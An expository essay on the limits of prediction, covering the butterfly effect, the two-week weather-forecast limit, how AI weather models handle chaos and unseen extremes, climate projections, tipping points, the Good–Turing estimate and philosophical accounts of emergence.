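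Nobody has proved either answer for three-dimensional flow. Palmer connects the question to one of the Clay Mathematics Institute's unsolved Millennium Prize problems, which asks whether smooth, unique solutions always exist. Among the partial results, *About local continuity with respect to L2 initial data for energy solutions* proves that solutions from certain starting states depend continuously on those states for some period of time. This does not rule out a limit for other starting states or longer periods.

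Palmer, Doering and Seregin conclude that the real butterfly effect exists "in an asymptotic sense", meaning that it holds for errors that are small compared with weather systems but large compared with the eddies that viscosity smooths away. Forecasters will have errors of this kind for the foreseeable future, so the energy spectrum matters more to them than the unproved theorem.

The maggoty apples in Palmer's title, an example from the physicist Michael Berry, illustrate how a tiny error can differ in kind from no error. Someone who bites an apple and finds half a maggot has eaten the other half. The smaller the piece he finds, the more he has eaten, but if he finds none, he may have eaten none. Similarly, smaller and smaller errors all lead to roughly the same forecast horizon, but with no error, forecasts would have no such limit.

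### Where the two weeks came from

Knowing that the atmosphere is chaotic is not enough to determine how many days ahead the weather can be forecast. Lorenz (1982) pointed out that the atmosphere's failure to repeat itself shows that it is unstable, but not how soon errors become large. Most estimates of that time come from running a model twice from slightly different states and treating one run as the real weather and the other as the forecast. Their accuracy therefore depends on how realistically the model simulates the growth of errors.

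*Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning* (Vonich and Hakim, 2026) traces the two-week figure to a 1966 report by Jule Charney and colleagues, though people often credit it to Lorenz. Errors in an early model of the global atmosphere had doubled every five days, and extrapolating from this gave about two weeks. At that rate, an error grows about sevenfold in two weeks.

Lorenz was more cautious. *Exploring the Origin of the Two-Week Predictability Limit* reports that he was reluctant to name a maximum range because his procedure was far from the true equations of the atmosphere. It also notes that his 1969 model lacked baroclinic instability, the process by which temperature contrasts between warm and cold regions feed storms. Joseph Smagorinsky, another pioneer of weather modelling, put the limit at "at least 3 weeks".

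*Climatic Predictability* (Lorenz, 1975) reported that errors in large models generally doubled every two to four days. These models could not represent the smallest motions, so Lorenz estimated their effect separately. He reasoned that small-scale errors reach their full size within a fraction of a day and, after about a day, produce errors of around 1 °C and 1 metre per second in the larger motions. These larger-scale errors then double every three days, like any others. He concluded that the absolute limit for forecasting day-to-day weather is "a few weeks".

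Later simulations have changed this estimate only slightly. Zhang and colleagues (2019), as cited by Vonich and Hakim, found that a tenfold reduction in today's starting errors would extend useful mid-latitude forecasts to about 15 days. Other researchers used models detailed enough to represent large thunderclouds and ran pairs of simulations with nearly identical starting conditions. The simulations in each pair became as different as they could be after about 17 days in the middle latitudes and more than 20 in the tropics. Two weeks is a fair round number for ordinary weather in places like Edinburgh, but the limit depends on the region and on what counts as a useful forecast.

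Today's forecasts fail mostly because small errors in the large weather patterns grow. Observations tens of kilometres apart give almost no information about individual clouds, so errors at that scale are already as large as they can get. Durran and Gingrich (2014) likewise found that large-scale errors, rather than errors that spread up from the smallest eddies, may often limit regional forecasts. Better measurement therefore still helps, and the limit of 1969 would begin to apply only after the large-scale errors had shrunk a great deal.

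### Fitting a forecast to weather that has already happened

Vonich and Hakim dispute the two-week limit using an AI weather model. Such a model is a neural network that predicts the state of the atmosphere some hours ahead from its present state, then uses that prediction as its next input. Developers usually train it on a reanalysis, a record of past weather that combines observations with a physics-based model.

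They used a version of Google DeepMind's GraphCast model with a grid spacing of one degree, about 110 km at the equator. They ran a forecast from every midnight and noon of 2020, 732 in all, and compared each one with the actual weather over the next 14 days. They then calculated how changing each number in the starting state would change the forecast error, adjusted the state to reduce the error, and repeated this many times.

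Adjusting the starting conditions cut the average forecast error at ten days by 86%, and by at least 77% in every case. For 61 of the starting times, Vonich and Hakim fitted the starting conditions to 32 days of weather. The resulting forecasts of the large-scale pressure pattern remained measurably better than the unadjusted ones until day 33, and they met a common standard for practical usefulness for 27.5 days.

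Nobody could have issued these forecasts, because the method needs the outcome in order to find the starting state. In the logistic map at r = 4, for example, anyone who already knows the population at step 20 can reproduce it exactly by moving the starting value of 0.2 by less than two millionths. That match would be no evidence that anybody could have predicted the population. Fitting a month of global weather is much harder than fitting one number, since the starting state contains only about 1.6% as many numbers as the weather it has to match. GraphCast evidently has trajectories that stay close to the real weather for a month, which is an achievement for the model.

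A fairer test of prediction is how long the forecasts stayed good after the period used to fit them. The starting conditions fitted to 14 days of weather lost their advantage at around day 30, about 16 days after that period ended. A forecast issued on day 14 would last about as long under the conventional limit, so this part of the result does not conflict with that limit.

The second test was to run Pangu-Weather, an AI model from the Chinese company Huawei, from the adjusted starting states. If the adjustments had merely moved those states closer to the truth, a different model should have improved nearly as much as GraphCast. Pangu-Weather's improvement peaked at 21%, on day four. Many of the adjustments must therefore have made up for GraphCast's errors. An earlier test by Vonich and Hakim on a single heatwave had suggested otherwise, because both models' ten-day forecasts improved by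 similar amounts.

The 21% figure is the best evidence here about the atmosphere itself. It suggests that today's estimates of the starting state contain large-scale errors that forecasters could in principle correct. Vonich and Hakim claim only that good starting states exist, and leave open whether anyone can find them in time to issue a forecast. Their grid was also too coarse to include the small motions that Lorenz's argument depends on.

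### AI models without the butterfly effect

Tobias Selz and George Craig, of the German Aerospace Center, asked in 2023 whether AI weather models reproduce the growth of very small errors. As Palmer describes the experiment, they compared pairs of forecasts from Pangu-Weather, an AI model, with pairs from ICON, a physics-based model. The two models behaved alike when the starting conditions within each pair differed by a realistic amount. Selz and Craig then divided the starting differences by 1,000. These tiny differences grew very quickly in ICON, first at small scales, as Lorenz's argument predicts, but did not grow rapidly in Pangu-Weather.

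An AI model can lack the butterfly effect and still forecast well. Sidik (2023), in *AI meets its match*, explains that measurement errors are still so large that the effect is negligible by comparison. But researchers cannot use such a model to find out how far ahead the weather is predictable, because it leaves out the effect that sets the limit. This is another reason to doubt that GraphCast's month of skill is strong evidence about the atmosphere itself.

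Selz and Craig tested more AI models in 2026 and found the same gap across very different designs. They suspected the training data, which the models had in common. One possible explanation was that reanalyses never contain tiny errors, only small-scale errors that have already grown to full size.

In *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past*, Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues (2026) tested a broader explanation, that coarse-graining is the cause. Coarse-graining means describing a system with fewer, broader variables that leave out detail. They used a simple system of equations, also devised by Lorenz, in which 8 slow variables represent large-scale weather and 256 fast ones represent small-scale motions. They trained 12 networks of identical design, varying the time between successive snapshots and whether a network saw only the slow variables or both sets.

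The networks trained on the coarsest data forecast the slow variables well but did not reproduce the butterfly effect, the rapid growth of tiny errors. Those trained on complete data reproduced it much as the true equations do, but their forecasts of the slow variables were about seven times worse. These networks used no reanalysis data, so the peculiarities of such data cannot fully explain the missing butterfly effect. Hassanzadeh and colleagues argue that a network trained on coarse data learns the average influence of small motions on large ones without the fast-growing errors of the small motions.

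Coarse-graining does not remove chaos. In the AI models, a small difference still grows exponentially, but at a rate that does not depend on its size. Hassanzadeh and colleagues note that this resembles the 1963 model. Such an AI model therefore has one of Lorenz's butterfly effects, sensitivity to small differences, but lacks the other, a finite limit on how far ahead the weather can be forecast. A forecaster who trusted the model would conclude that better measurements can always extend the forecast.

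The researchers also trained networks to run the weather backwards. Their network for real weather made useful forecasts for 9.1 days and "backcasts" for 6.5. Physics-based models cannot run backwards because friction and the mixing of heat smooth out differences over time, and reversing these processes makes tiny errors grow rapidly. In the simple system, complete data made the backcasts fail, as they should.

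Hassanzadeh and colleagues also tested a working weather model, Pangu-Weather, using four published versions that step forward by 24, 6, 3 or 1 hours. The growth of tiny errors in the one-hour version came close to that in ICON, but its useful forecasts lasted only 2.0 days, compared with 9.3 for the 24-hour version. This fits their explanation but is weaker evidence than the simple system provides, because the one-hour version must reuse its own output 24 times for each day it forecasts, so errors unrelated to the butterfly effect also have more chances to accumulate. The one-hour version also produced too much variation at the smallest scales, and Hassanzadeh and colleagues do not claim to have reproduced the real butterfly effect.

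Newer AI models, which generate many possible forecasts instead of one, might do better. Chen, Oskarsson and colleagues (2026), in *Butterfly Effect and the Kinetic Energy Cascade*, compared four of them with the physics-based forecasts of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts. They ran 50 five-day forecasts with each, all from a single date in June 2021. In all four models, errors spread from small scales to larger ones, as they should, but Chen and colleagues conclude that the models do not reproduce the rapid early growth of errors at small scales well.

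The evidence for that conclusion is narrow. At a wavelength of about 400 km, three of the four models began with as much disagreement among their forecasts as the physics-based system had. That was already the maximum, so they could not have shown rapid growth. The fourth, NeuralGCM, began with much less disagreement, and it did not grow, possibly because 400 km is close to the finest detail that model can represent. The other three would need a test like Selz and Craig's, with much smaller starting differences.

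### Forecasting with fifty runs

Forecasters never know the exact state of the atmosphere, so they run their models from many starting states that fit the observations about equally well. This set of runs is called an *ensemble*, and Palmer gives 50 as the typical number. If 30 of the 50 runs show rain in Edinburgh next Thursday, the chance of rain is about 60%, before any correction for the model's known biases.

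Forecasters can also use the ensemble to tell how far ahead a particular forecast can go, by looking at how quickly its 50 runs spread apart. Palmer illustrates this with Lorenz's 1963 model by following a small ring of starting states. If the ring starts in one part of the attractor, it hardly spreads. If it starts in another, it stretches into a banana shape, and it is unclear whether the system will switch wings. If it starts almost midway between the wings, it scatters over both, and no useful forecast is possible. The weather's predictability varies in a similar way, so its average horizon of about two weeks can be longer or shorter on a given day.

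A single forecast hides this uncertainty and may describe weather that could not occur. Many AI models are trained to minimise the average squared error, which favours predicting the mean of the possible outcomes. If a storm will pass either north or south of a city, the mean is a weak, blurred storm over the city itself. Beucler, Neelin and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Pathways from Weather to Climate*, identify this as a reason that such models smooth away extremes and newer ones generate ensembles. In an ensemble, the storm would pass north of the city in some runs and south in others.

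Relief agencies now use these probabilities to send food and medicine before a disaster, instead of waiting for it to happen as they used to. They weigh the costs in advance, choose a probability at which they will act, and send supplies if the forecast exceeds it. Ensembles have also changed the models. Small motions that a model doesn't resolve can affect large ones in more than one way, so most weather models now represent the small motions partly with random numbers, a practice that began in 1999.

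As forecasts extend further ahead, the spread of the ensemble approaches the normal variation in weather for the time of year, and the forecast chance of rain approaches its long-run average. This corresponds to the logistic map forecast returning to 20.5%. Ensembles remain useful further ahead than single forecasts, up to about 23 days according to a 2015 study by Roberto Buizza and Martin Leutbecher. Leung and colleagues attribute the extra time mainly to forecasting averages over several days and to slow-changing parts of the climate system, such as the ocean.

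### Two kinds of climate prediction

Scientists publish projections for the year 2100 even though nobody can say whether it will rain in three weeks. These are different kinds of prediction, which Lorenz distinguished in his 1975 paper. Predictions of the first kind are about what will happen and when, such as whether next winter will be colder than normal. Predictions of the second kind are about how the statistics of the weather would change if conditions changed. His example was a doubling of carbon dioxide in the atmosphere. Predicting its effects does not involve predicting whether or when it will occur.

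The logistic map gives an exact example of the second kind. At r = 4, the population is above 0.9 for 20.5% of the time. If r falls to 3.6, the share falls to zero, because r × x × (1 − x) can never exceed r/4, which is then 0.9. We can predict this from the rule and the new value of r, without measuring the population, even though the map is still chaotic at 3.6 and its long-term path is unpredictable.

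Climate projections use the same idea. Carbon dioxide is like a parameter because it changes how readily heat escapes to space, whatever the day's weather. Two simulations with very slightly different starting conditions will have different weather on 1 July 2090. But if each simulates enough years with the same carbon dioxide, their average temperatures and frequencies of hot days should agree, because the errors that ruin a daily forecast change the order of events, and these statistics don't depend on the order.

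Predictions of the first kind are sometimes possible beyond a few weeks. The daily and yearly cycles repeat, so forecasters can predict that January will be colder than July in any year. The ocean changes more slowly than the air, and if a certain pattern of sea temperatures favours wet winters, forecasters can use it for as long as they can predict the pattern. Lorenz observed that predictability at these ranges depends on how slowly large errors approach their maximum. Forecasters can learn little about this from how fast tiny errors grow, so a model that gives a good estimate of the two-week limit may not help them predict next winter. Lorenz also made one very safe forecast of the first kind, that the next ice age would not begin within a century.

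### What climate projections assume

A climate projection for doubled carbon dioxide assumes that the new conditions lead to only one set of long-run statistics. Lorenz called a system with only one such set *transitive*. An *intransitive* system has two or more possible climates under the same conditions, and its starting state determines which one lasts forever. A marble in a bowl with two hollows is a simple example. Lorenz noted that laboratory experiments with heated, rotating pans of water have produced both types of behaviour, and said that nobody knew which type the Earth was.

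He was most interested in a third possibility, an *almost intransitive* system, which has a single set of statistics over an endless run but can stay in one pattern for a very long time before moving to another. Some scientists had suggested that ice ages and the warm periods between them are two such patterns. If so, a thousand-year simulation might cover only one of them, and a scientist who took its averages for the permanent climate would be wrong.

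Slow variations make the climate easier to predict in the first sense, because the coming decade is likely to resemble the present one, but harder to predict in the second sense, because one simulated decade is then a poor sample of the long run. Lorenz described this as perhaps unexpected. To measure the effect of carbon dioxide, scientists need simulations that last longer than the slow variations do. In the mid-1970s the large models ran at most about 100 times faster than real time, so a simulated century took at least a year of computing.

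The people who use projections usually want something between the two kinds of prediction. As Lorenz noted, they care less about the statistics of an endless simulation with doubled carbon dioxide than about how the next century will differ from this one. The difference depends partly on the present state of the oceans and ice, and partly on how much carbon dioxide people emit, which no model of the atmosphere can predict. Scientists therefore make separate projections, each conditional on a different amount of emissions.

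The model's rule must also remain correct under conditions nobody has observed. Climate models cannot compute every cloud, so they use *parameterizations*, formulas that estimate the combined effect of small processes from the large-scale conditions. Lorenz warned that a formula that fits today's data may fail in conditions outside the range of those data. For instance, some models of his time used the Earth's temperature to calculate how much sunlight it reflects. All the standard weather measurements behind that relationship came from a warm period, so the relationship may not have held in an ice age.

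The same problem is more serious for AI models, which must learn most or all of the rule from data. Beucler and colleagues argue that this widens the gap between weather and climate beyond the usual distinction that weather depends on the starting state and climate on outside conditions. A weather model can be trained on decades of day-to-day changes, but there is no record of the Earth with twice its present carbon dioxide. They therefore ask that any AI climate model have separate inputs for influences such as greenhouse gases and land use, so that scientists can change one while holding the others fixed. They also ask that the model be tested on conditions outside its training data, including extremes.

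## Behaviour a system has never yet shown

A climate model can fit every past observation and still be wrong about a warmer Earth. The same problem arises whenever someone uses a record of what a system has done to work out what else it can do. A short record is sometimes enough, but in other cases no record from the same conditions would be, however long.

### Five values of r

The logistic map has only one parameter, but its long-run behaviour changes a great deal with it. This is what happens from almost every starting population:

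| r | Long-run behaviour | Values |
|---|---|---|
| 2.8 | Settles at one value | 0.6429 |
| 3.2 | Alternates between two | 0.5130, 0.7995 |
| 3.5 | Cycles through four | 0.8750, 0.3828, 0.8269, 0.5009 |
| 3.83 | Cycles through three | 0.1561, 0.5047, 0.9574 |
| 3.9 | Chaotic | Irregular, between about 0.095 and 0.975 |

A *bifurcation* is a change in the kind of long-run behaviour as a parameter passes some value. One occurs at r = 3. A population of 1 − 1/r stays the same from year to year, and each year multiplies a small deviation from it by about 2 − r. At r = 2.8 the factor is −0.8, so the deviation switches sides every year and shrinks by a fifth. At r = 3.2 the factor is −1.2, so the deviation grows until the population alternates between two values. The factor is −1 at r = 3, which matches the threshold derived algebraically earlier.

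An ecologist who knows the rule can work out the whole table on a pocket calculator. Suppose a second ecologist has only a record from r = 3.2, starting after the population has settled into alternating between 0.5130 and 0.7995. These add up to 1.3125, so the rule next x = 1.3125 − x fits the record perfectly, and a longer record of the same two values would not help her choose between this rule and the true one. But the two rules make different predictions for other populations. Under the false rule, a population of 0.6 would alternate with 0.7125 for ever, while under the true rule it would end up alternating between 0.5130 and 0.7995. She also could not learn from the false rule that cycles of three or chaos are possible at other values of r.

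She would do much better if she knew that the rule had the form r × x × (1 − x). One pair of successive years would then give her r, since 0.7995/(0.5130 × 0.4870) is 3.2, and she could try other values of r. Records from several values of r would help her less. From cycles of one, two and four she might correctly guess that a cycle of eight comes next, but she would have no reason to expect a cycle of three.

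### Systems with more than one attractor

A system can also have unseen behaviour at its present parameter values. Under the rule dx/dt = x − x³, x approaches 1 if it starts above 0, and −1 if it starts below 0. Both end points are attractors, and the set of starting states that lead to an attractor is its *basin of attraction*. A system with two or more attractors is *multistable*. Nerve cells may be multistable, since in some models a cell can either rest or fire repeatedly under the same conditions.

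Someone who has only watched starts above 0 cannot tell what happens below it, however precise their measurements. For negative x, the rule might be x + x²/c, where c is any positive number. This joins the original rule smoothly at 0 and leaves the path from every positive start unchanged, but it takes every negative start to −c. The second attractor could therefore be at −1, −3 or −1,000.

Göring, Hess and colleagues (2024), in *Out-of-Domain Generalization in Dynamical Systems Reconstruction*, worked out when a computer can learn about unvisited basins from records of visited ones. They began with methods that build a rule from a list of candidate terms, such as x, x² and x³. They proved that if the list contains the right terms, a single trajectory normally determines the rule everywhere, including in unobserved basins.

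The exception is a trajectory that satisfies an algebraic equation in those terms. For example, if a record has already settled at x = 1, then x, x² and x³ all equal 1, and the record shows only that their coefficients add up to zero. A record of x on its way from 0.5 to 1 is enough to show that the coefficients are 1, 0 and −1, which imply the attractor at −1. The second ecologist's record began too late, so it had the same defect as the settled one.

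Göring and colleagues then dropped the list and assumed only that the rule was smooth. They proved that infinitely many rules then reproduce the observed basins perfectly but are wrong by at least some fixed amount elsewhere. The proof requires a multistable system and a technical condition on the unseen region, but it doesn't depend on how a computer scores its errors during training. The rules x + x²/c are a simple example of such a family.

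The theorem shows only that the data do not determine which rule is right. A training method might still lead to the right rule, so Göring and colleagues tested three common kinds of model on the Duffing system, an oscillator that can come to rest in either of two positions. They trained each kind 50 times on four trajectories from one basin. The models reproduced that basin but not the other, and more data from the same basin did not help. The networks could represent both basins, and learned both when given data from both. But when the researchers trained those networks further on one basin alone, the error in the other rose about 20-fold.

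Chaos alone does not cause this problem. Göring and colleagues note that existing methods can learn a chaotic attractor from a fairly short record if it is the system's only attractor. From one long run of Lorenz's 1963 model, a forecaster could therefore learn almost everything the model does at its usual parameter values, but still be unable to predict which wing of the attractor it will be on after a hundred loops.

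### Anticipating a tipping point

*In-context learning to predict critical transitions in dynamical systems* (2026) defines a tipping point as a change in conditions that triggers an abrupt and possibly irreversible move to a different kind of behaviour. Forecasters would like to predict a tipping point that the system has never passed before.

In the logistic map, an observer who slightly disturbs the steady population at r = 2.6, 2.7 and 2.8 will find that 60%, 70% and 80% of the disturbance remains after a year. If she extends this trend, it reaches 100% at r = 3, where the steady population does become unstable. Researchers call this increasingly slow recovery *critical slowing down*. She can use the trend to predict when the steady state will end, but the size of the swings that replace it depends on how the map responds to larger disturbances, which she hasn't tried.

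*Ultra-Early Prediction of Tipping Points* (2026) applies the same idea to more complicated records. It divides a record into windows, trains a small neural network on each, measures the stability of the trained networks and extends the trend. The paper tests this method on synthetic systems and eight real datasets. It also predicts a date when the Atlantic's main overturning circulation will tip, though nobody can check that prediction yet.

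*Early warning skill, extrapolation and tipping for accelerating cascades* (2025) gives examples in which extrapolating such trends fails. In one, the outside influence on the system reverses direction. In another, the disturbance that recovers most slowly early on is not the one that eventually grows. Some tipping points also happen without such a warning. A hard enough knock will send a marble from one hollow into another, even if the shape of the first hollow has not changed beforehand. A parameter that changes too fast for the system to keep up can have a similar effect.

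Predicting what the system will do after it tips is harder. Trede, Doll and colleagues (2026), in *Topological Out-of-Domain Generalization in Dynamical Systems Reconstruction*, tried this with Lorenz's 1963 model. Chaos sets in when the parameter he set to 28 in his second equation rises past about 24.74. They trained neural networks only on lower values, at which trajectories settle into one of two steady states, and then extrapolated to higher ones. Ordinary networks failed at the onset of chaos, but networks in which the parameter affected only a few connections continued to match the true system well beyond it.

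A second change separated the connections that move a steady state from those that control how fast disturbances grow. With this change, networks trained only on steady behaviour in the Selkov oscillator (a model of a chemical cycle in cells) correctly predicted where oscillations would begin and stop.

Göring and Trede belong to the same research group, and the two results are compatible. Trede and colleagues succeeded by adding the assumptions that the parameter enters the rule in a simple way and affects few of its terms. Both hold for the textbook equations they used, but they acknowledge that other systems may violate these assumptions. A record from before the tipping point may not be enough to tell whether a system violates them.

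### Storms left out of the training data

A *gray swan* is an extreme event that nobody has observed but that can be foreseen from physical knowledge. *Assessing Catastrophes* traces the definition to Ning Lin and Kerry Emanuel's 2015 work on tropical cyclones. In *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?* (2025), Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues therefore made artificial gray swans by withholding real storms from an AI weather model.

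Sun and colleagues used reanalysis data for 1979 to 2015 and FourCastNet, which needs little enough computing to be trained many times. Stronger tropical cyclones have lower pressure at their centres, so they deleted the data for every moment when the pressure anywhere in the tropics was below 988 hectopascals (hPa). This removed a quarter of the data and, roughly, all cyclones of Categories 3 to 5, the strongest on the usual scale. They also made a control set, which lost just as much data but kept all the strong storms. Another set lost strong storms only in the North Atlantic, and another only in the western Pacific. They trained five networks on each of these four sets and five on the complete data.

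Sun and colleagues tested the networks on 20 Category 5 cyclones from 2018 to 2023, each with a pressure below 970 hPa. They ran every network from 51 slightly different starting states per storm. The networks trained on the complete data or the control set predicted the storms fairly well but somewhat underestimated their strength.

The networks that had never seen a strong tropical cyclone did much worse. Their typical forecasts barely went below 980 hPa. When they started from a storm that was already stronger than any in their training data, they forecast that it would weaken. None of their forecasts reached the lowest pressures observed, and the few that got down to 970 hPa did so only because the simulation was breaking down. These networks were about as good as the others at forecasting ordinary weather, weaker cyclones and the paths of strong ones, so a standard accuracy test would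 not have revealed the problem.

Training on strong tropical cyclones from other regions did help. Networks trained without any from the North Atlantic still forecast that Category 5 storms there would intensify, often to well below 970 hPa, and the same was true of the western Pacific. For three of the 13 Pacific storms, they did about as well as the networks trained on all the data. Mid-latitude storms did not help, even though the training data without strong tropical cyclones still contained many with equally low pressure. Mid-latitude storms draw their energy from temperature contrasts, whereas tropical cyclones draw theirs from condensing water vapour, and pressure and wind are related differently in the two. The networks could generalise from strong tropical cyclones in one region to those in another, but not from weak tropical cyclones to strong ones.

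This is good evidence because the control set rules out the possibility that the networks simply had too little data, but it covers only one model and one type of extreme. Sun and colleagues expect other AI weather models to share the weakness because they learn in similar ways, but they didn't test any. They also acknowledge that some other extremes might be learnable from milder examples.

### Dubai's rain and record heat

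In April 2024 a storm flooded Dubai. Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues report in *Predicting regional gray swans via translocation* (2026) that the heaviest rainfall was 60 mm in 12 hours, averaged over a square 100 km across. The highest figure for that area in the training data of the main AI weather models was 33 mm. Five days ahead, two of these models, GraphCast and AIFS, still forecast more than 50 mm, while a third, FuXi, forecast less than 33 mm.

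The storm was new to Dubai, but the models' training data included similar storms elsewhere in the Northern Hemisphere that had brought as much rain or more. Sun and colleagues call this a *regional* gray swan, as opposed to a *global* one, which is stronger than any similar event anywhere in the training data. They distinguish two ways a model could forecast the Dubai rain. It could *extrapolate* from weaker storms nearby, or it could *translocate*, which means applying what it had learned from strong storms in other places.

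To find out which, they altered the training data so that similar storms outside the Dubai area never brought more than 30 mm in 12 hours, and trained GraphCast further on the result. Its forecast for Dubai fell to just over 30 mm, although it still predicted the storm's winds and pressure well. GraphCast evidently applies what it learns about rain in one place to another. The experiment is weaker evidence that the model cannot extrapolate, because they capped the heavy storms' rainfall instead of deleting those storms, and so trained GraphCast on a false pattern in which powerful storms bring only moderate rain.

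GraphCast also underestimated extremes that were not new. Sun and colleagues examined the five wettest storms of this type from 2020 to 2023, which brought 90 to 100 mm in 12 hours. The training data included a similar storm with 126 mm, but GraphCast's five-day forecasts peaked at only 30 to 60 mm. This is partly because such models smooth out small, intense features. So when a model underestimates an unprecedented event, the lack of precedent may not be the cause.

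This matters for a dispute about record temperatures. In *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*, Zhang, Fischer and colleagues (2026) collected every case in 2018 and 2020 in which heat, cold or wind broke a location's record for that month, with records counted from 1979. Most of the AI models they tested forecast temperature better overall than the leading physics-based model, but the physics-based model forecast the record-breaking events better at almost every lead time. The AI models' errors grew almost in proportion to the margin by which an event broke the record, as if the old record loosely capped their forecasts.

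Wessel, Spuler and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat*, replied that the comparison was unfair because the AI models forecast an average, which mutes extremes, while the physics-based model produced a single possible outcome. They compared ensembles instead, for heat in 2022. Depending on the forecast range, 39% to 45% of the records were hotter than every run in the physics-based ensemble. For two AI ensembles, the figure was between 9% and 21%.

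A standard statistical correction reduced the physics-based figure to between 9% and 16%, so that gap came largely from runs that were too cool or too much alike. But the AI ensembles still gave better probabilities of a record than the corrected physics-based ensemble. The result depends somewhat on which temperature data are treated as correct. Two standard reconstructions of the year's weather contained about 620,000 and 800,000 heat records, but shared only about 320,000. The AI models lost most of their lead when checked against one of these reconstructions, but were ahead again when checked against readings from 5,778 weather stations.

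Wessel and colleagues make the stronger case about which system to use for heat forecasts, at least for that year, but they don't claim to have shown that AI models can extrapolate. A record temperature in London may be ordinary in Madrid, so a model could forecast many local records by translocation alone. For cyclones, Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues (2026) found in *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* that the best AI ensemble located about 90% of the 2025 storms they compared more accurately than the physics-based ensemble did, but still forecast peak winds that were too weak. *Operational tropical cyclone forecasting with AI* describes a newer model, trained partly on a database of past cyclones, that predicts both the tracks and the intensity of cyclones at least a day further ahead than leading operational models. The weak winds were therefore not an unavoidable fault of AI models, although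 neither test excluded strong storms from the training data.

Researchers can also search for unseen events instead of waiting for them. In *Gray Swan Factory*, Hakim and Agrawal (2026) started with Hurricane Fiona, which travelled north over the Atlantic in 2022. They used a weather model to look for small changes to the starting conditions that would send it west into the United States, like Hurricane Sandy in 2012. They found such changes, and the simulated storm's central pressure was more than 20 hPa lower than Sandy's. The model can therefore produce such a storm, but we can conclude that the atmosphere can too only if the model is accurate under conditions it has never been tested on.

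### The chance that the next observation is new

People can sometimes estimate how likely they are to see something new without knowing what it will be. Suppose a naturalist has caught 1,000 moths in a light trap, and 40 of the species turned up exactly once. The chance that the next moth belongs to a species she hasn't caught is about 40/1,000, or 4%. In general,

chance of a new kind ≈ kinds seen exactly once / number of observations

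The statistician I. J. Good published this estimate in 1953 and credited the idea to Alan Turing, so it is known as the Good–Turing estimate. To see why it works, suppose the naturalist picks one of the 1,000 moths at random and pretends that it arrived last. It would have been new to her if no other moth in the trap was of its species, which is true of 40 of the 1,000. If the moths could equally well have arrived in any order, the real next moth is in almost the same position as the one she picked.

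She cannot tell from the estimate what the new species will look like or how many are left to find. The missing 4% could be 40 species that each make up 0.1% of the moths, or 4,000 species that each make up 0.001%. It almost certainly does not include a common species, because one that made up 1% of the moths would have only about a 1 in 23,000 chance of being absent from 1,000 catches.

The estimate assumes that the order of the observations doesn't matter. If she caught all the moths in June and carries on into October, the next moth is not like a random member of the first thousand, and the 4% no longer applies. The estimate can fail completely for the logistic map. At r = 3.2, the settled population, rounded to two decimal places, alternates between 0.51 and 0.80. If each rounded value counts as a kind, a record of 1,000 years contains two kinds, 500 times each. No value appears exactly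 once, so the estimated chance of a new one is zero. If r then rises to 3.9 after a year at 0.80, the next five values are 0.63, 0.91, 0.31, 0.83 and 0.55, all of them new.

A system can behave in a new way even if its parameters stay the same. If a marble is in the same hollow in a thousand observations, the estimated probability of finding it elsewhere is zero, but one hard knock can prove that estimate wrong. The observations all came from one hollow, so they were not a random sample of what the marble can do.

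Weather records provide a real example of changing conditions. If the climate were stable and no year were more likely than another to be extreme, the latest of 40 Julys in any place would have a 1 in 40 chance of being the hottest and the same chance of being the coldest. Heat and cold records should then be about equally common. Zhang and colleagues compared 2020 with the 39 years from 1979 to 2017 and counted 162,751 heat records and 32,991 cold ones, a ratio of almost five to one. One heatwave can set thousands of these records at neighbouring points, so a single year's ratio is only a rough guide, but the excess of heat records is consistent with a warming climate.

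## What emergence means, and which meaning concerns capabilities

The Good–Turing estimate gives the chance of seeing something new but doesn't describe what it will be. To describe a new kind of behaviour before anyone has seen it, a forecaster has to derive it from what she knows about the system. People often say this is impossible because the behaviour is "emergent". Whether they are right depends on which of the word's several meanings they intend.

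In the widest sense, an emergent property is one that a whole has and its parts lack. McKenzie uses this definition, which makes *novelty* the criterion for emergence, and so does Fromm in *Types and Forms of Emergence*. Fromm counts the function of any machine as an emergent property of its components. Telling the time is an emergent property of a clock, for example, because no single wheel or spring does it. But the clockmaker knew what the clock would do before building it, so novelty alone does not make a system's capabilities unpredictable.

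### What a perfect calculator could not know

Broad (1925), in *Mechanism and Its Alternatives*, called the behaviour of a whole emergent only if nobody could deduce it, even in theory, from complete knowledge of how the parts behave alone and in other combinations. He used the clock as an example of something that is not emergent, because someone who had never seen one could work out how it behaves from its construction and the general laws of mechanics.

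Broad's best candidate for emergence was chemistry. A chemist of the time could study silver, chlorine and every other compound of either, and would still have to examine a sample of silver chloride to learn its properties. Broad thought that the proportions and arrangement of the silver and chlorine completely determine those properties, with nothing else at work, but he knew of no general law from which a chemist could calculate them.

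He argued that to explain a whole, people need to know how each part behaves separately and how the separate behaviours combine. Two taps that each deliver 10 litres a minute alone may deliver less than 20 together if they share a pipe, because each may run more slowly. Physicists had found one law for combining forces that worked in every new case they tried, but chemists had found nothing similar.

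Emergence in this sense makes a system's repertoire unpredictable, as Broad himself concluded. Chemists cannot know that they have found all of a compound's properties until they have tried it with every other compound, at every temperature and pressure.

He then imagined a "mathematical archangel" that could do any calculation and see the structure of atoms. If chemistry is emergent, even the archangel could not predict silver chloride. If it isn't, the archangel could deduce that nitrogen and hydrogen form ammonia, that ammonia dissolves readily in water, and what ammonia would do in a person's nose and nerves. But it still could not deduce that the person would smell anything, or what it would smell like.

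Chemistry soon became a weaker example. *Social Emergence and Unpredictability* (Lohse, 2025) recounts how, from the late 1920s, quantum physics let chemists predict key properties of compounds that nobody had yet observed. These predictions are approximate and do not cover every property, and philosophers still argue about the rest. The smell of ammonia is a harder case, but it matters less for capabilities, because an onlooker can check whether a task has been accomplished without sharing anybody's experience. If the behavior of living bodies also follows from their parts, the archangel could predict that a person who sniffs ammonia will step back.

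### Unpredictable from what?

In 1948 the philosophers Carl Hempel and Paul Oppenheim replied that a property is emergent only relative to a particular theory and particular facts about the parts. They compared calling an event "unpredictable" to calling a line "parallel" without saying what it is parallel to. A property can therefore stop being emergent when the theory improves. The properties of silver chloride were emergent relative to the chemistry Broad knew, but much less so relative to quantum chemistry.

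The two ecologists studying the logistic map were in a similar position. The first could derive chaos from the true rule, but nobody could have derived it from the false rule that fitted the second ecologist's record.

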